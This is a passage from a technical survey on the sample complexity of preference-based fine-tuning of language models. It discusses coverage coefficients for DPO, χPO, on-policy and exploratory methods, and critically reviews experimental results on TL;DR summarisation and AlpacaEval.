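Always giving a is a minimax winner in the first case, and always giving b is one in the second. Each of these policies has a coverage coefficient of 2. The labels are coin flips in both cases, so they don't indicate which policy to choose. An equal mixture of a and b loses to c 65% of the time, and always giving c loses 70% of the time to a in the first case and to b in the second. Even the best compromise, which gives c about 43% of the time and divides the rest equally between a and b, has a duality gap of 0.34 in both cases.

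Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a and b tie with each other, they have the same reward and must do equally well against c. With general preferences, it is not enough for the data to include a minimax winner, because whether it is a winner depends on opponents that may be missing from the data.

### Local coverage and iterative χPO

Huang and colleagues replace single-policy coverage with a condition on opponents, called local coverage. Let Π_C be the set of policies whose χ² divergence from π_ref is at most C for every prompt. Local coverage holds if some policy in Π_C does almost as well against the learned policy as the strongest opponent does. The data therefore only need to cover a sufficiently strong opponent of whichever policy the learner returns. In the example, the condition fails for a learner that gives b in the first case, because c is the only response that beats b.

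Their algorithm, iterative χPO, finds an approximate minimax winner by letting a policy play against itself.

1. Fit a preference function ℓ̂ to the n labelled comparisons by least squares.
2. Draw m further pairs of responses from π_ref, which need no human labels.
3. Start with π_ref. In each iteration, draw a response b from the current policy for each prompt, and score any response a by its predicted margin ℓ̂(x, a, b).
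4. Update the policy to raise these scores, while penalising both its distance from the current policy and its χ² and KL divergences from π_ref. A regression on the m unlabelled pairs carries out the update.
5. After T iterations, return an equal mixture of all the policies.

The χ² penalty keeps each policy's ratio to π_ref at or below order 1 + 1/β, as in ordinary χPO. This prevents the self-play from moving to responses for which ℓ̂ is unreliable. With high probability, the duality gap is at most of order

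s_C + C·[V_max·log(|Π|/δ)/√m + log(|Π|·|L|/δ)/√n]

for the best choice of C ≥ 1, where L is the class of preference functions and V_max limits the quantities in the regression. The term s_C is the extra margin by which the strongest opponent of π̂ outdoes the strongest one in Π_C. V_max multiplies only the term with m, so unlabelled data can offset a large value.

If every policy's divergence is at most C, s_C is zero. Huang and colleagues state that order C/ε² comparisons are then enough, but a bound proportional to C/√n gives order C²/ε². The square is expected because the data must cover two responses at once, one from the learned policy and one from its opponent.

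### Returning to Bradley–Terry labels

With Bradley–Terry labels, the policy that wins most often against any given opponent is the one that gives the response with the highest reward. Local coverage then requires only that the data cover the best response to each prompt, which is single-policy coverage of the optimal policy. An offline method can therefore learn win rates and convert them into rewards only at the end, much as SE-POPO does online.

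Suppose that for each prompt, the policy π\* that always gives the best response has a coverage coefficient of at most C.

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood. As before, the root mean square error of its win probabilities on pairs from μ is at most √(2·log(N/δ)/n) with high probability.
2. Among policies with a coefficient of at most C for each prompt, let π̂ be one that, according to the predictions, wins at least half the time against every other. Such a policy exists because the game is symmetric and mixtures of covered policies are also covered.
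3. Move from pairs drawn from μ to pairs drawn from π̂ and π\*. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to both responses multiplies the error by at most C, instead of √C for one response. The true win rate of π̂ against π\* is therefore at least ½ − C·√(2·log(N/δ)/n).
4. A response whose reward is x below the best wins against it with probability ½ − ½·tanh(x/2). For x between 0 and R_max, tanh(x/2) is at least x·tanh(R_max/2)/R_max. The regret of π̂ is therefore at most 2R_max/tanh(R_max/2) times the shortfall in its win rate.

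For R_max of at least 1, regret of at most ε then requires only order

R_max²·C²·log(N/δ)/ε²

comparisons. The exponential disappears even though the dataset is fixed, and the coverage coefficient enters squared. In the last step, the logistic curve is never inverted where it is flat, because both responses are compared with each other and a win rate close to one half means that their rewards are close.

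The lower bound shows that when C is below exp(R_max), every method needs at least order C²/ε² comparisons on some problem, so the dependence on C² cannot be improved in this range. With larger C, estimating rewards becomes the better option because C·exp(R_max) grows more slowly than C². At R_max = 9, the two upper bounds are about equal when C is 100. At R_max = 15 and the same C, avoiding the exponential reduces the bound by a factor of about 145.

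The practical gain for language models is limited. If C is the density ratio for one particular long response, it can easily exceed exp(R_max), and a bound that depends on C² would then be worse than one that keeps the exponential. The new bound is more useful when many responses are equally good and the optimal policy can spread its probability over them, which keeps C small. Finding π̂ exactly also requires solving a game over all possible responses to a prompt. Iterative χPO approximates the solution under further assumptions about its policy class.

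A more basic restriction is that the argument requires π\* to give the best response to every prompt. Against a weaker comparison policy, a learned policy can win more than half of comparisons and still have a much lower average reward. Suppose its reward is 0.2 higher on 92% of prompts and 9 lower on the other 8%. It wins 50.6% of comparisons, but its average reward is 0.54 lower. The guarantees of FREEHAND and χPO still apply here because they hold against any covered policy, but that generality comes with a factor exponential in the reward range.

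The offline question is therefore open mainly for data that cover a good policy but miss the best responses. A bound that is polynomial in both R_max and C and holds against every covered comparison policy would show that the exponential can be removed. Showing that it can't would take a family of problems in which the number of comparisons needed grows like exp(R_max) while C and the number of candidate rewards stay fixed. The three-response example can't provide such a family, because the number of comparisons it needs levels off at C².

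## Whether the obstacle is the fixed dataset or the starting policy

When a dataset misses the best responses, a developer can ask annotators to label new responses that the model writes during training. The first of these still come from the starting policy. If that policy sometimes writes good responses, the new labels can greatly speed up learning. If it almost never does, online learning can fail just as offline learning can, because the data still contain too few good responses.

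### The cost of sampling only from the starting policy

Kim and colleagues study policies of the form

π_θ(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x)·exp(θ·φ(x,a)),

where φ is a known feature vector of length at most 1 and θ is a weight vector of length at most W. The target is the KL-optimal policy π_β, whose weights are θ\*. Its rewards are β·θ\*·φ, up to a constant for each prompt, so R_max can be as large as 2βW.

A sampling policy covers the target with coefficient C if, in every direction of feature space, the feature variance under the target is at most C times the variance under the sampling policy. Local coverage, C(t), is the largest such coefficient for any policy whose weights lie within distance t of the target's weights, θ\*. It is at most e^(2t), because these policies' probabilities differ from the target's by at most that factor. Shared features can make it much smaller. The starting policy has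 θ = 0 and may be as far as W from the target, so its coefficient is at most C(W). This bound can be as large as e^(2W), which equals exp(R_max/β), the exponential in the probability ratio.

For learners that use n random pairs from the starting policy, Kim and colleagues prove that the KL error KL(π_β‖π̂) is at least of order

min{C/n, 1/d²}

on some problem, where d is the number of responses and C is the local coverage at the starting distance. The second term appears because all the candidate targets are close to uniform, so even a poor guess has a small error.

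In a version of their construction with ten responses, the starting policy gives one response 99.1% of the time and each of the others about 0.1%. The target policy gives all ten about equally often, and the learner has to find the small differences between them. Among 10,000 random pairs from the starting policy, only about 20 compare a particular rare response with a different one. The same number of pairs from the target policy would include about 1,800 such comparisons.

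### How on-policy DPO improves its own data

On-policy DPO collects labels over several rounds. In each round, the current policy generates two responses to each of n prompts, annotators label the pairs, and the learner minimises the DPO loss on these new pairs.

The loss uses the original π_ref in every round. If each round instead used the previous round's policy as its reference, even a learner that solved every round perfectly would apply the reward again each time, and its policy after K rounds would be proportional to π_ref·exp(K·r/β). In the earlier three-response example with β = 1, four such rounds would move the policy from the intended (0.74, 0.20, 0.06) to about (0.03, 0.14, 0.84), which is the optimum for β = 1/4.

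Each round improves the coverage of the next. Suppose β = 1/4 in the three-response example, and the first batch leads the learner to underrate the rare response by 0.25. The new policy still gives that response 65% of the time, compared with 1% under π_ref. The share of pairs that compare it with another response rises from 2% to 45%, so the next batch can correct the error quickly.

More generally, a learner at distance t from the target is at a distance of about √(A·C(t)/n) after the next round, where A combines the constants, the dimension and the logarithms. The table shows this recursion for C(t) = e^(2t), an initial coverage coefficient of 1,000 and a batch size n for which A/n = 0.001.

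| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.45 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 7.4 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.086 | 1.2 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.034 | 1.1 | 0.033 |

If all four batches were drawn from π_ref, the distance would be about 0.5, and reaching 0.033 offline would take about 930 batches. But on-policy learning stops improving after the third round, because batch size then limits its accuracy. Reaching 0.01 would take batches about ten times as large.

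This limit matters for the headline comparison. To bring the distance below ε, which makes the KL error at most ε², Kim and colleagues give the following orders for a fixed reward range:

- offline, C/ε²;
- on-policy, the larger of C·ln(W/ε) and W²/ε².

In the paper's abstract-level summary, on-policy learning needs C·ln(1/ε) comparisons. With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 4,600 comparisons against 10 million offline, ignoring constants. However, C can be 1,000 only if W is at least 3.45, so the W²/ε² term is at least 119,000. On-policy learning therefore reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of at most about 84, not 2,000. The paper's "exponential separation" concerns the factor multiplying C, and the total number of comparisons still grows like 1/ε² once ε is small.

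The constants are also large. The theorem contains the factor 52·exp(4βW), which is about 2,800 at βW = 1, and another factor of at least order d². When R_max = 2βW, exp(4βW) equals exp(2R_max), so in this analysis collecting new data does not remove the exponential factor that comes from the logistic curve.

Batches can differ in size. The number of comparisons needed to shrink the distance by a fixed factor is proportional to C(t)/t². In the example, this ratio is 84 at the start, 7.4 at distance 1 and about 10,200 at distance 0.01. Annotation is therefore most useful at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the learner needs precision. Kim and colleagues show that if coverage worsens faster than the square of the distance, the total number of comparisons can be about the size of the first and last batches combined.

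### Choosing responses by their features

Kim and colleagues also construct a sampler that does not depend on how well π_ref covers the target. It uses G-optimal design, a classical method for choosing experiments to minimize the largest prediction variance. The method first chooses, for each prompt, a distribution over responses whose features differ in every direction the learner needs to measure, and then chooses how often to use each prompt. The resulting design, π^g, depends only on the features, so a developer can compute it before collecting any labels.

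Training takes two rounds, each with half its data from π^g and half from the current policy. The data from π^g make the first estimate reasonably accurate for every response, including those that π_ref almost never gives. The resulting policy covers the target well, so its responses make the second estimate accurate for the responses the target is likely to give. For small ε and a fixed reward range, the number of comparisons is of order d·W²/ε², where d is now the number of features and ε measures error weighted by the target's feature variance. This expression does not include C or the target's smallest feature variance.

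The second round is useful but not essential for avoiding C. Kim and colleagues prove that the squared prediction error for any response is at most d² times the average under π^g. A fixed dataset drawn entirely from π^g would therefore have a coverage coefficient of at most d² for every target, and a single round would need order d³·W²/ε² comparisons. For this class of policies, the exponentially large coverage coefficient comes from sampling responses from π_ref, not from fixing the dataset in advance.

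For language models, the design is hard to use. Computing it requires searching all possible responses to every prompt, and it may select strings that no annotator could sensibly judge. If every response has its own feature, the design samples all responses equally and d is the number of responses. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the computation can avoid solving a separate design problem for each prompt.

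### When the good response never appears

On-policy DPO needs a first batch of at least order C because that batch comes from π_ref. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) show what can happen with fewer comparisons, using online DPO, which adds one labelled pair per round, in a problem with two responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds has a regularised regret of at least 1/8. This is about six rounds at β = 0.05, 134,000 at 0.01 and 36 billion at 0.005. The same proof applies to offline DPO and to versions that collect large batches.

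For example, suppose the better of two responses has a reward that is higher by 1 but a reference probability of one in a million. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy produces it 99.8% of the time. Until the better response appears, every pair contains the common response twice, and the DPO loss is the same for all policies. If the learner leaves its policy unchanged until then, the better response takes about 500,000 pairs on average to appear.

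Even then, the better response loses its first comparison 27% of the time. After such a loss, maximum likelihood would make the response even rarer, and an online learner might not sample it again. A batch large enough to contain the response many times protects against this, which is another reason the batch-size condition in Kim and colleagues' theorem matters.

Xie and colleagues prove their bound for passive exploration, where annotators label whatever the current policy writes. Their own method, XPO, avoids the bound by exploring deliberately. Kim and colleagues take this bound and a result by Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, to mean that any learner starting from such a policy needs exponentially many samples, online or not. That conclusion is too broad if "samples" means human labels.

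XPO compares a response from the current policy with one from π_ref, and adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses sampled from π_ref. The DPO loss can outweigh this term where the labels already favour a response, but where the labels provide no information, the term determines which response becomes more likely. In the two-response example, it moves probability from the common response to the unseen one, so annotators soon compare the two. When there are many possible responses, an unseen one is usually bad, and the learner relies on shared features to limit how many kinds it has to try. For softmax policies with d features, Foster and colleagues state that XPO needs on the order of d²/ε² labels, up to logarithmic and reward-scale factors, with no coverage coefficient.

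### Labels and draws from the model

Foster and colleagues separate two costs that most sample-complexity bounds combine: the number of responses that receive feedback and the number that the learner draws from a model. They prove that every algorithm in their framework needs at least order

min{C_max, exp(R_max/β)}

draws on some problem, where C_max is the largest ratio π_β/π_ref. This holds even if the learner may sample from any policy in the class, not just the reference policy. It also limits running time, since each draw takes time. Good coverage is therefore necessary for efficient computation, even though the number of labels can be small without it.

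In the example with a one-in-a-million response, the bound is about a million draws. But a learner could discard the duplicates and have annotators compare only the two distinct responses. By the earlier calculation for a reward gap of 1, about 20 labels would separate them by two standard errors. A developer could also collect those labels before training. Passive learning wastes labels because it labels every pair drawn, and most pairs contain nothing new.

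With language models, discarding duplicates would not work, because almost every long response is unique. The learner needs features to judge which new responses are worth labelling. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, does this for softmax policies. It draws many responses from π_ref to narrow the search, then requests feedback on relatively few. The number of labels is polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε, and the number of draws is polynomial in these and C_max.

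The extra draws during exploration seem to matter. XPO explores only with policies from the softmax class, and Foster and colleagues prove that no label-efficient method of this kind can run in polynomial time, even if its running time is allowed to grow polynomially with C_max. SpannerSampling avoids this restriction by combining draws from π_ref into an exploratory distribution outside the class. Under additional assumptions, exploring token by token can also replace coverage of whole responses with coverage of individual tokens. For the earlier 100-token response, this lowers the ratio from about 14,000 to 1.1.

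These results fit with those of Kim and colleagues. Once good responses appear in the data, on-policy training makes them more common and reduces the number of further labels needed. But it does not help them appear in the first batch, which takes a better starting policy, more draws, deliberate exploration or responses from another source. The exploration in SE-POPO addresses a different exponential factor, which arises when a good response is compared with a much worse one.

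### Paying for coverage once

Fresh data can help without many rounds of training. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) analyses a two-stage method. Annotators first label m pairs from π_ref, and the learner fits a reward model and computes the KL-optimal policy for that model. This intermediate policy then generates n more pairs for annotation. The learner refits the reward model on both sets and returns the new KL-optimal policy.

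With η = 1/β and rewards bounded by B, regularised regret of order ε requires

- m of order η²·D²·e^B·log N;
- n of order η·e^B·log N/ε.

N is the size of the reward class at a suitable precision. D² is the maximum, over all prompts and responses, of the comparison version of the earlier coefficient D(x,a)², with data drawn from π_ref.

The first stage only has to estimate every reward to within β. An error of this size changes a response's probability by at most a constant factor, so the intermediate policy covers the final one. Zhao and colleagues show that the ratio between the intermediate policy and any policy used in the error bound is at most e⁴, or about 55, whatever the value of D². The number of comparisons the second stage needs to reduce the error to ε therefore doesn't grow with D².

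The table compares this total with η·D²·log N/ε, the rate when coverage multiplies the entire sample size. It uses η = 10 and D² = 100, and leaves out constants, log N and the factor e^B.

| Regularised regret ε | Two stages, coverage added | One stage, coverage multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |

The second stage gives no gain when ε equals β, which is also where the fast rate for regularised regret begins. For smaller errors, it saves most of the comparisons. Two stages are also easier to organise than continuous annotation, since people need to label only one more batch of responses after the initial dataset.

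The condition on D² is demanding, however, because it covers every response, not just those of a good policy. If the rewards of different responses are unrelated and one response has a reference probability of one in a million, D² is about a million. Zhao and colleagues also analyse coverage within a KL ball, the condition that Song and colleagues use for RLHF. Under that condition, the coverage coefficient multiplies η/ε, and it is not known whether it can be added instead.

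### Why greedy sampling does not contradict the lower bound

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* reaches a conclusion that seems to conflict with the need for deliberate exploration. In its online algorithm, annotators compare a response from the current policy with one from π_ref. The learner fits a Bradley–Terry model to all labels so far and adopts the KL-optimal policy for the estimated rewards, with no bonus for exploration. Over T rounds, total regularised regret is at most of order

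exp(η)·d_E·log(N·T/δ),

where d_E measures how many substantially different comparisons the reward class allows. Regret therefore grows only logarithmically with T.

The result depends on the rewards being bounded. With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty prevents a candidate policy from making any response more than exp(η) times as likely as it is under π_ref. Ordinary sampling from π_ref therefore eventually produces any response that a candidate policy could favour, and the factor exp(η) in the bound accounts for how long this may take. The factor is 2.7 at η = 1 but 4.9×10⁸ at η = 20, where the bound is uninformative until T is at least that large. The offline bound has a larger factor, exp(2η + 1).

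Xie and colleagues' lower bound applies when β is small, where a delay exponential in 1/β is possible, and the upper bound for greedy sampling does not rule out such a delay. In simulations from 2025 with six actions and η = 1, greedy sampling performed about as well as methods with an exploration bonus, although its total regret was slightly higher. These simulations test whether exploration is needed when π_ref already covers all the actions well, but they don't test the case where passive exploration fails.

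### When the model's own responses are poor training data

Experiments also show that new responses from the model are not always better training data than existing ones. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM*, trained several models with DPO for one or two rounds. The fixed data came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from many models, and the on-policy data came from the model being trained. A preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

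| Model | Before training | Fixed data | Own responses | Fixed data twice | Fixed data, then own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 |

Llama-3, which had already been through instruction and preference training, gained most from its own responses. Zephyr gained more from the fixed data at first, but after one round of training on that data it gained more from its own responses. The smaller models did better with the fixed data in both rounds, although some of the differences are small.

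Sun and colleagues suggest that diverse responses matter early in training and high-quality ones matter later. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses written by Llama-3, which were better than the UltraFeedback responses but less diverse. In the first round, the Llama-3 responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 responses raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback data. Zephyr's own responses raised it the most at that stage, by 12.5 points.

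They also propose a test for choosing between the two sources. PairRM compares the model's responses with the fixed responses to the same prompts, and the developer uses whichever source wins more often. Before training, Llama-3's responses won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. (The paper's caption defines the score as the share won by the fixed data, but the algorithm and results require it to be the share won by the model's responses.) The test picked the better source for all three models in the first round. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Zephyr's responses then won 58% of comparisons, but the fixed data still led to a larger gain.

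These experiments fit the theory better than they fit a general rule that on-policy data is preferable, although they do not measure a coverage coefficient and they change response quality and diversity along with the source. A fixed dataset can contain good responses that the starting model rarely writes, and training on it can make the model's later responses worth labelling. Zephyr reached 19.2% after two rounds on its own responses, but 33.3% after one round on fixed data followed by one on its own responses.

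## What experiments show about coverage and log-ratios

The theorems relate error to coverage, but they don't establish how good coverage is when developers train an actual language model. Several experiments from 2024 to 2026 give some idea, because they report how far training moved a model from its starting point. Most use TL;DR summarisation, in which a model condenses a Reddit post. The public dataset has about 93,000 human comparisons for training, and the models come from Pythia, a family of small open language models. Another language model then judges the summaries.

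### DPO and χPO with weak regularisation

In 2025, Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the models' summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates (%) and standard errors over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the data.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
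| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one epoch, the two methods perform about equally well. Longer training and a smaller β hurt DPO far more, and at the same β DPO also moves further from π_ref in KL divergence. (The paper describes χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the values in the table differ by a factor of ten.)

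These results fit the earlier four-response example, where χPO tolerated a small β better. They are a weaker test of the claim that no choice of β fixes DPO, because χPO's penalty is the KL divergence plus the χ² divergence and so is at least as strong as DPO's at the same β. The table also has no larger β at which DPO might have kept its performance through longer training. At each method's best setting in the table, the scores are 56.5% and 55.8%, a difference well within the errors. χPO therefore helps a developer who chooses β or the training length badly, but gives little benefit to one who tunes both.

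### Adding a KL penalty or new responses

In 2024, Song and colleagues tested HyPO with the same β, batch size and learning rate as DPO, so the main difference between the two methods is HyPO's KL penalty. GPT-4 judged 600 summaries. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs, with KL divergence in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | KL(π‖π_ref) |
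|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 ± 2.5 | 44.90 ± 1.29 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 ± 2.4 | 27.07 ± 2.34 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 ± 0.4 | 68.95 ± 3.08 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 ± 1.9 | 48.98 ± 4.23 |

The penalty clearly reduces the KL divergence. The evidence that it improves quality is weaker, because the smaller model's gain is only about twice its standard error across runs. The choice of test posts adds uncertainty too. A win rate near 50% on 600 summaries has a standard error of about 2 points, and variation across runs does not capture this error if every run uses the same posts. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO still performs worse than online RLHF, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than their theory allows for.

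In 2026, Kim and colleagues tested whether generating new responses during training improves DPO. They started from a Pythia model (1.4B in the text, though the linked checkpoint is the 1B version). In each of five rounds, on-policy DPO generated two new summaries per post, which a 6.9B reward model labelled. Off-policy DPO trained for five epochs on the pairs from the first round. The judge, gpt-5-mini, compared the results with the starting model. Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO improved substantially, while off-policy DPO levelled off early and declined after its first epoch.

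This design controls for where the first responses come from, but not for the number of labels. On-policy DPO had five times as many labelled pairs as the off-policy learner, whereas the theory compares learners with equal numbers. Some of the off-policy learner's decline may come from repeating the same pairs, which also hurt DPO in the longer runs of Huang and colleagues. A direct test would give the off-policy learner five fresh batches from the starting model.

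### The gap between DPO and RLHF

*Beyond RLHF* has the widest comparison, testing its three estimators alongside DPO, RLHF and REBEL. REBEL fits differences in log-ratios to differences in a reward model's scores. GPT-4 compared 600 summaries with human-written ones. The spreads are standard deviations over three runs.

| Method | Win rate (%), 2.8B | KL, 2.8B | Win rate (%), 6.9B | KL, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
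| DPO | 47.3 ± 1.0 | 64.35 ± 0.68 | 55.6 ± 0.5 | 54.45 ± 0.82 |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 49.1 ± 1.4 | 31.42 ± 0.79 | 59.0 ± 0.7 | 24.20 ± 0.92 |
| REBEL | 71.0 ± 1.3 | 25.67 ± 0.61 | 82.5 ± 0.9 | 29.80 ± 0.71 |
| Preference distillation | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 28.38 ± 0.82 | 83.9 ± 0.6 | 29.05 ± 1.02 |
| RLHF | 72.0 ± 0.7 | 24.94 ± 1.12 | 82.0 ± 0.9 | 24.38 ± 0.77 |
| Reverse-KL minimisation | 73.0 ± 0.9 | 25.91 ± 0.94 | 84.0 ± 1.0 | 24.12 ± 0.63 |

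RLHF stays much closer to the starting model than DPO and wins far more often. Distance alone cannot explain this gap, and it matters less than which responses a policy moves towards. With the 6.9B model, preference maximum likelihood and reverse-KL minimisation end at almost the same KL divergence, yet their win rates differ by 25 points.

The last four methods in the table have the advantages of a separate reward model, new responses drawn during training and about 8.5 passes through the posts instead of one. Their training takes about two and a half days instead of a few hours. They also generate summaries at a temperature of 0.7, while DPO and maximum likelihood use 0.1. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. The experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

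The drop in KL from DPO to maximum likelihood has a similar problem. *Beyond RLHF* attributes the drop to the explicit KL penalty, but maximum likelihood also used a third of the learning rate and batches eight times as large, so it made an eighth as many updates. Fewer updates at a lower learning rate could also reduce the KL. The HyPO experiment is cleaner evidence for the penalty's effect.

Preference distillation does better than its theorem suggests. Its bound contains the same coefficient C_Π as the bound for maximum likelihood, but its win rates match those of reverse-KL minimisation. This is probably because the implementation samples new responses from the current policy, while the theorem assumes pairs drawn from the sampling policy.

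### Larger models and different judges

Three of the papers also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, but none reported the spread of its results. Kim and colleagues found a length-controlled win rate of 45.4% after three rounds of on-policy DPO, compared with 41.3% after three epochs of off-policy DPO. They also tested the prediction that using the previous round's policy as the reference applies the reward repeatedly. REBEL, which uses that reference, fell from 43.8% in the third round to 42.9% in the fifth, while a corrected version rose to 44.1%. Differences of about one point between single runs support the prediction only weakly.

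Scores also vary between papers for the same model. Before any training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 26.0% in Song and colleagues, 29.6% in *Beyond RLHF* and 32.0% in Kim and colleagues. This 6-point range is larger than HyPO's gain over DPO (30.7% against 28.4%) or the gains from on-policy training. The HyPO run included a length penalty that the DPO run lacked.

The ranking of methods can depend on the benchmark or the judge. In *Beyond RLHF*, REBEL scores 52.0% on AlpacaEval against DPO's 44.7%, but 39.8% on Arena Hard against DPO's 45.1%. On TL;DR with the 2.8B model, GPT-4 rates maximum likelihood slightly above DPO, while the trained reward model scores DPO higher. The theorems define regret by a human reward, for which win rates from model judges are only a proxy.

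### Converting KL divergence into coverage

The reported KL values give a lower bound on the coverage coefficient. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality

C^π = E_π[exp(log(π/π_ref))] ≥ exp(E_π[log(π/π_ref)]) = exp(KL(π‖π_ref)).

The bound holds for averages over prompts as well.

The conversion requires the KL divergence of a whole response, not an average per token. Song and colleagues and *Beyond RLHF* both define it over whole responses, and the reported values are consistent with that. The summaries have up to 53 tokens, and at that length 64.35 nats is about 1.2 per token and 24.94 is about 0.47. If 64.35 were the average per token, the starting model would have to give the chosen tokens a typical probability of 10⁻²⁸ or less, which is implausible.

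| Policy | KL(π‖π_ref) | C^π is at least |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 2.8B | 64.35 | 9×10²⁷ |
| DPO, 6.9B | 54.45 | 4×10²³ |
| HyPO, 2.8B | 48.98 | 2×10²¹ |
| Preference maximum likelihood, 2.8B | 31.42 | 4×10¹³ |
| RLHF, 2.8B | 24.94 | 7×10¹⁰ |
| Reverse-KL minimisation, 6.9B | 24.12 | 3×10¹⁰ |

The true coefficients may be far larger, because a few responses with very high ratios can dominate the average. For example, if the log-ratio were normally distributed with mean 25 and standard deviation 5, C^π would be about 2×10¹⁶, while exp(25) is about 7×10¹⁰.

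The bound's interpretation depends on how sampling temperature enters the KL estimates. If the estimates are averages of log(π/π_ref) over summaries sampled at a low temperature, the bound applies to the sharpened policy that generated those summaries, because that policy's KL divergence from π_ref is at least as large as the reported value. If the calculation also applied the temperature to the reference model, the bound instead describes coverage by a sharpened reference policy.

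The theorems need coverage by the sampling policy μ, which is not π_ref in the TL;DR dataset. The comparisons date from 2020, before Pythia existed, so the responses came from other sources. Those sources may cover the trained policy better than π_ref does, but their coverage could still be poor. If μ differed from the trained policy by only 0.2 nats per token, the coverage coefficient over 53 tokens would be at least 40,000.

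The RLHF figure also gives a rough lower limit on the reward range. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the log-ratios of the optimal policy cannot exceed the range of the learned reward divided by β. If training came close to the optimum, a KL divergence of 24.94 at β = 0.05 means that the learned reward spans at least about 1.25.

### What these coefficients mean for the bounds

Suppose a pessimistic learner had to match the 2.8B RLHF policy, and π_ref had generated the 93,000 comparisons. The regret bound for χPO contains the factor √(C^π/n), which would be about 850. Even if every other factor were 1, the bound would be useless for a reward range of a few units. For √(C^π/n) to be at most 0.1, C^π could be at most 930, which would limit the KL divergence to 6.8 nats, or 0.13 per token.

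Density-ratio bounds are therefore numerically uninformative for every policy in the table, but they can be informative for policies closer to π_ref. For example, a policy that draws 16 responses from π_ref and returns the best can return a given response only if it is among the 16 draws, so no response becomes more than 16 times as likely. C^π is therefore at most 16, and √(C^π/n) is at most about 0.013.

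Longer responses make the problem worse. If a model moved 0.47 nats per token over a 1,000-token response, the KL divergence would be 470 nats and C^π would be above 10²⁰⁰.

Yet RLHF works well in these experiments. After training with a reward model fitted to a fixed set of human comparisons, the 2.8B model produced responses that were typically e²⁵ times as likely as before, and GPT-4 preferred 72% of them to human-written summaries. With a coefficient above 10¹⁰, the density-ratio bounds would allow the reward model to be completely wrong about such responses. Its success suggests that what it learned from the sampled responses generalized to new ones.

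### Whether feature-level coverage could do better

Generalised coverage allows for this kind of transfer. For linear rewards, researchers could estimate this coverage by sampling responses from the sampling policy and the trained policy, computing the model's last-layer features for each set, and comparing the covariance matrices of the two sets of features.

Suppose the reward is linear in 2,000 features and the coefficient is 10. With 93,000 comparisons, the typical reward error under the target is of order √(10 × 2,000/93,000), or about 0.46, before the factor from the logistic curve. That is a meaningful guarantee, unlike 850, though not a strong one. The coefficient of 10 is an assumption, and for several reasons the real value might be much larger or might not be enough.

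The coefficient depends on the worst direction in feature space. If some feature has variance 0.001 under the sampling policy and 1 under the target, the coefficient is at least 1,000, even if the reward does not depend on that feature. This could happen when a trained model adopts a new format or style.

The calculation also assumes fixed features. This is reasonable for a reward model that adds a shallow network to a frozen language model, a design *Beyond RLHF* describes as usually sufficient. DPO changes the network that produces the features, so the assumption is less reasonable there, and the coefficient could again be the density ratio.

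Good feature coverage would not remove the exponential dependence on the log-probabilities either. For maximum likelihood on TL;DR, *Beyond RLHF* uses γ = 0.01. To predict a win rate of 88%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2, the model must give two responses log-probabilities that differ by 200 nats, so the bound B on the centred log-probabilities is at least 100. At B = 100, even the direct argument for converting squared errors into KL divergence has a factor of about e²⁰⁰/40,000, or 2×10⁸².

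Measuring the coverage coefficient directly would help more than further conversions from KL divergence. The earlier T5-large experiment by Agarwal and colleagues measured log-ratio differences, and Pukdee and colleagues measured learned reward gaps on Llama embeddings, but neither quantity gives a coverage coefficient. Under the on-policy theory, the coefficient should fall sharply after the first large batch, which a direct measurement could test. Kim and colleagues report win rates and reward scores for each round, but not coverage, so their experiments show that performance improves but not that better coverage is the cause.
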